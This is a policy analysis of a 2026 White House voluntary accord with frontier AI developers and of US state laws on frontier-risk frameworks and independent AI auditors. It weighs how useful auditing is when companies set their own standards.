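On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promise "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A committee of each company's board will review the internal and external auditors' reports.

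This is closer to assurance than most earlier promises, because the auditor examines the company's controls as well as its models, and someone senior has to read the result. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

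| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, convened the board committee that checks compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the controls, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing which standards it will audit against. Because these standards are internal, the accord could repeat the problem seen with the EU platforms, where companies set their own benchmarks. An auditor free to criticise the standards would be much more useful than one that only checks compliance with them.

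CAISI's testing agreements let government experts examine models, including before release, but NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. The agreements concern national security and AI capabilities, so they are not a general audit of how a company manages its risks.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks, but it does not require them to hire an independent auditor. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

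*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to be confident about detailed rules. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying what they say. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but verification is the harder part, and the report says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

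Illinois's SB 315 is the only American measure described here that makes developers hire an outside auditor. Large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frontier frameworks. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill.

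To check compliance with the law, an auditor largely checks whether the company has published a suitable framework and followed it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing for dangerous cyber capabilities once a year, and does so. An auditor could reasonably find that it complied, even if it released six models with greater capabilities between tests. Whether Illinois auditors can object to a weak framework will probably matter more than how often they audit.

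Other state laws concern the auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law.

A register would let buyers and regulators see who claims to be qualified, and the state could revoke a dishonest auditor's registration. It could also do harm if it defines "audit" too broadly. Academics who test a model without the company's permission carry out some of the most independent assessments available, and most of them would have little reason to register as auditors. California should apply the rule only to people who sell audits or carry out those required by law.
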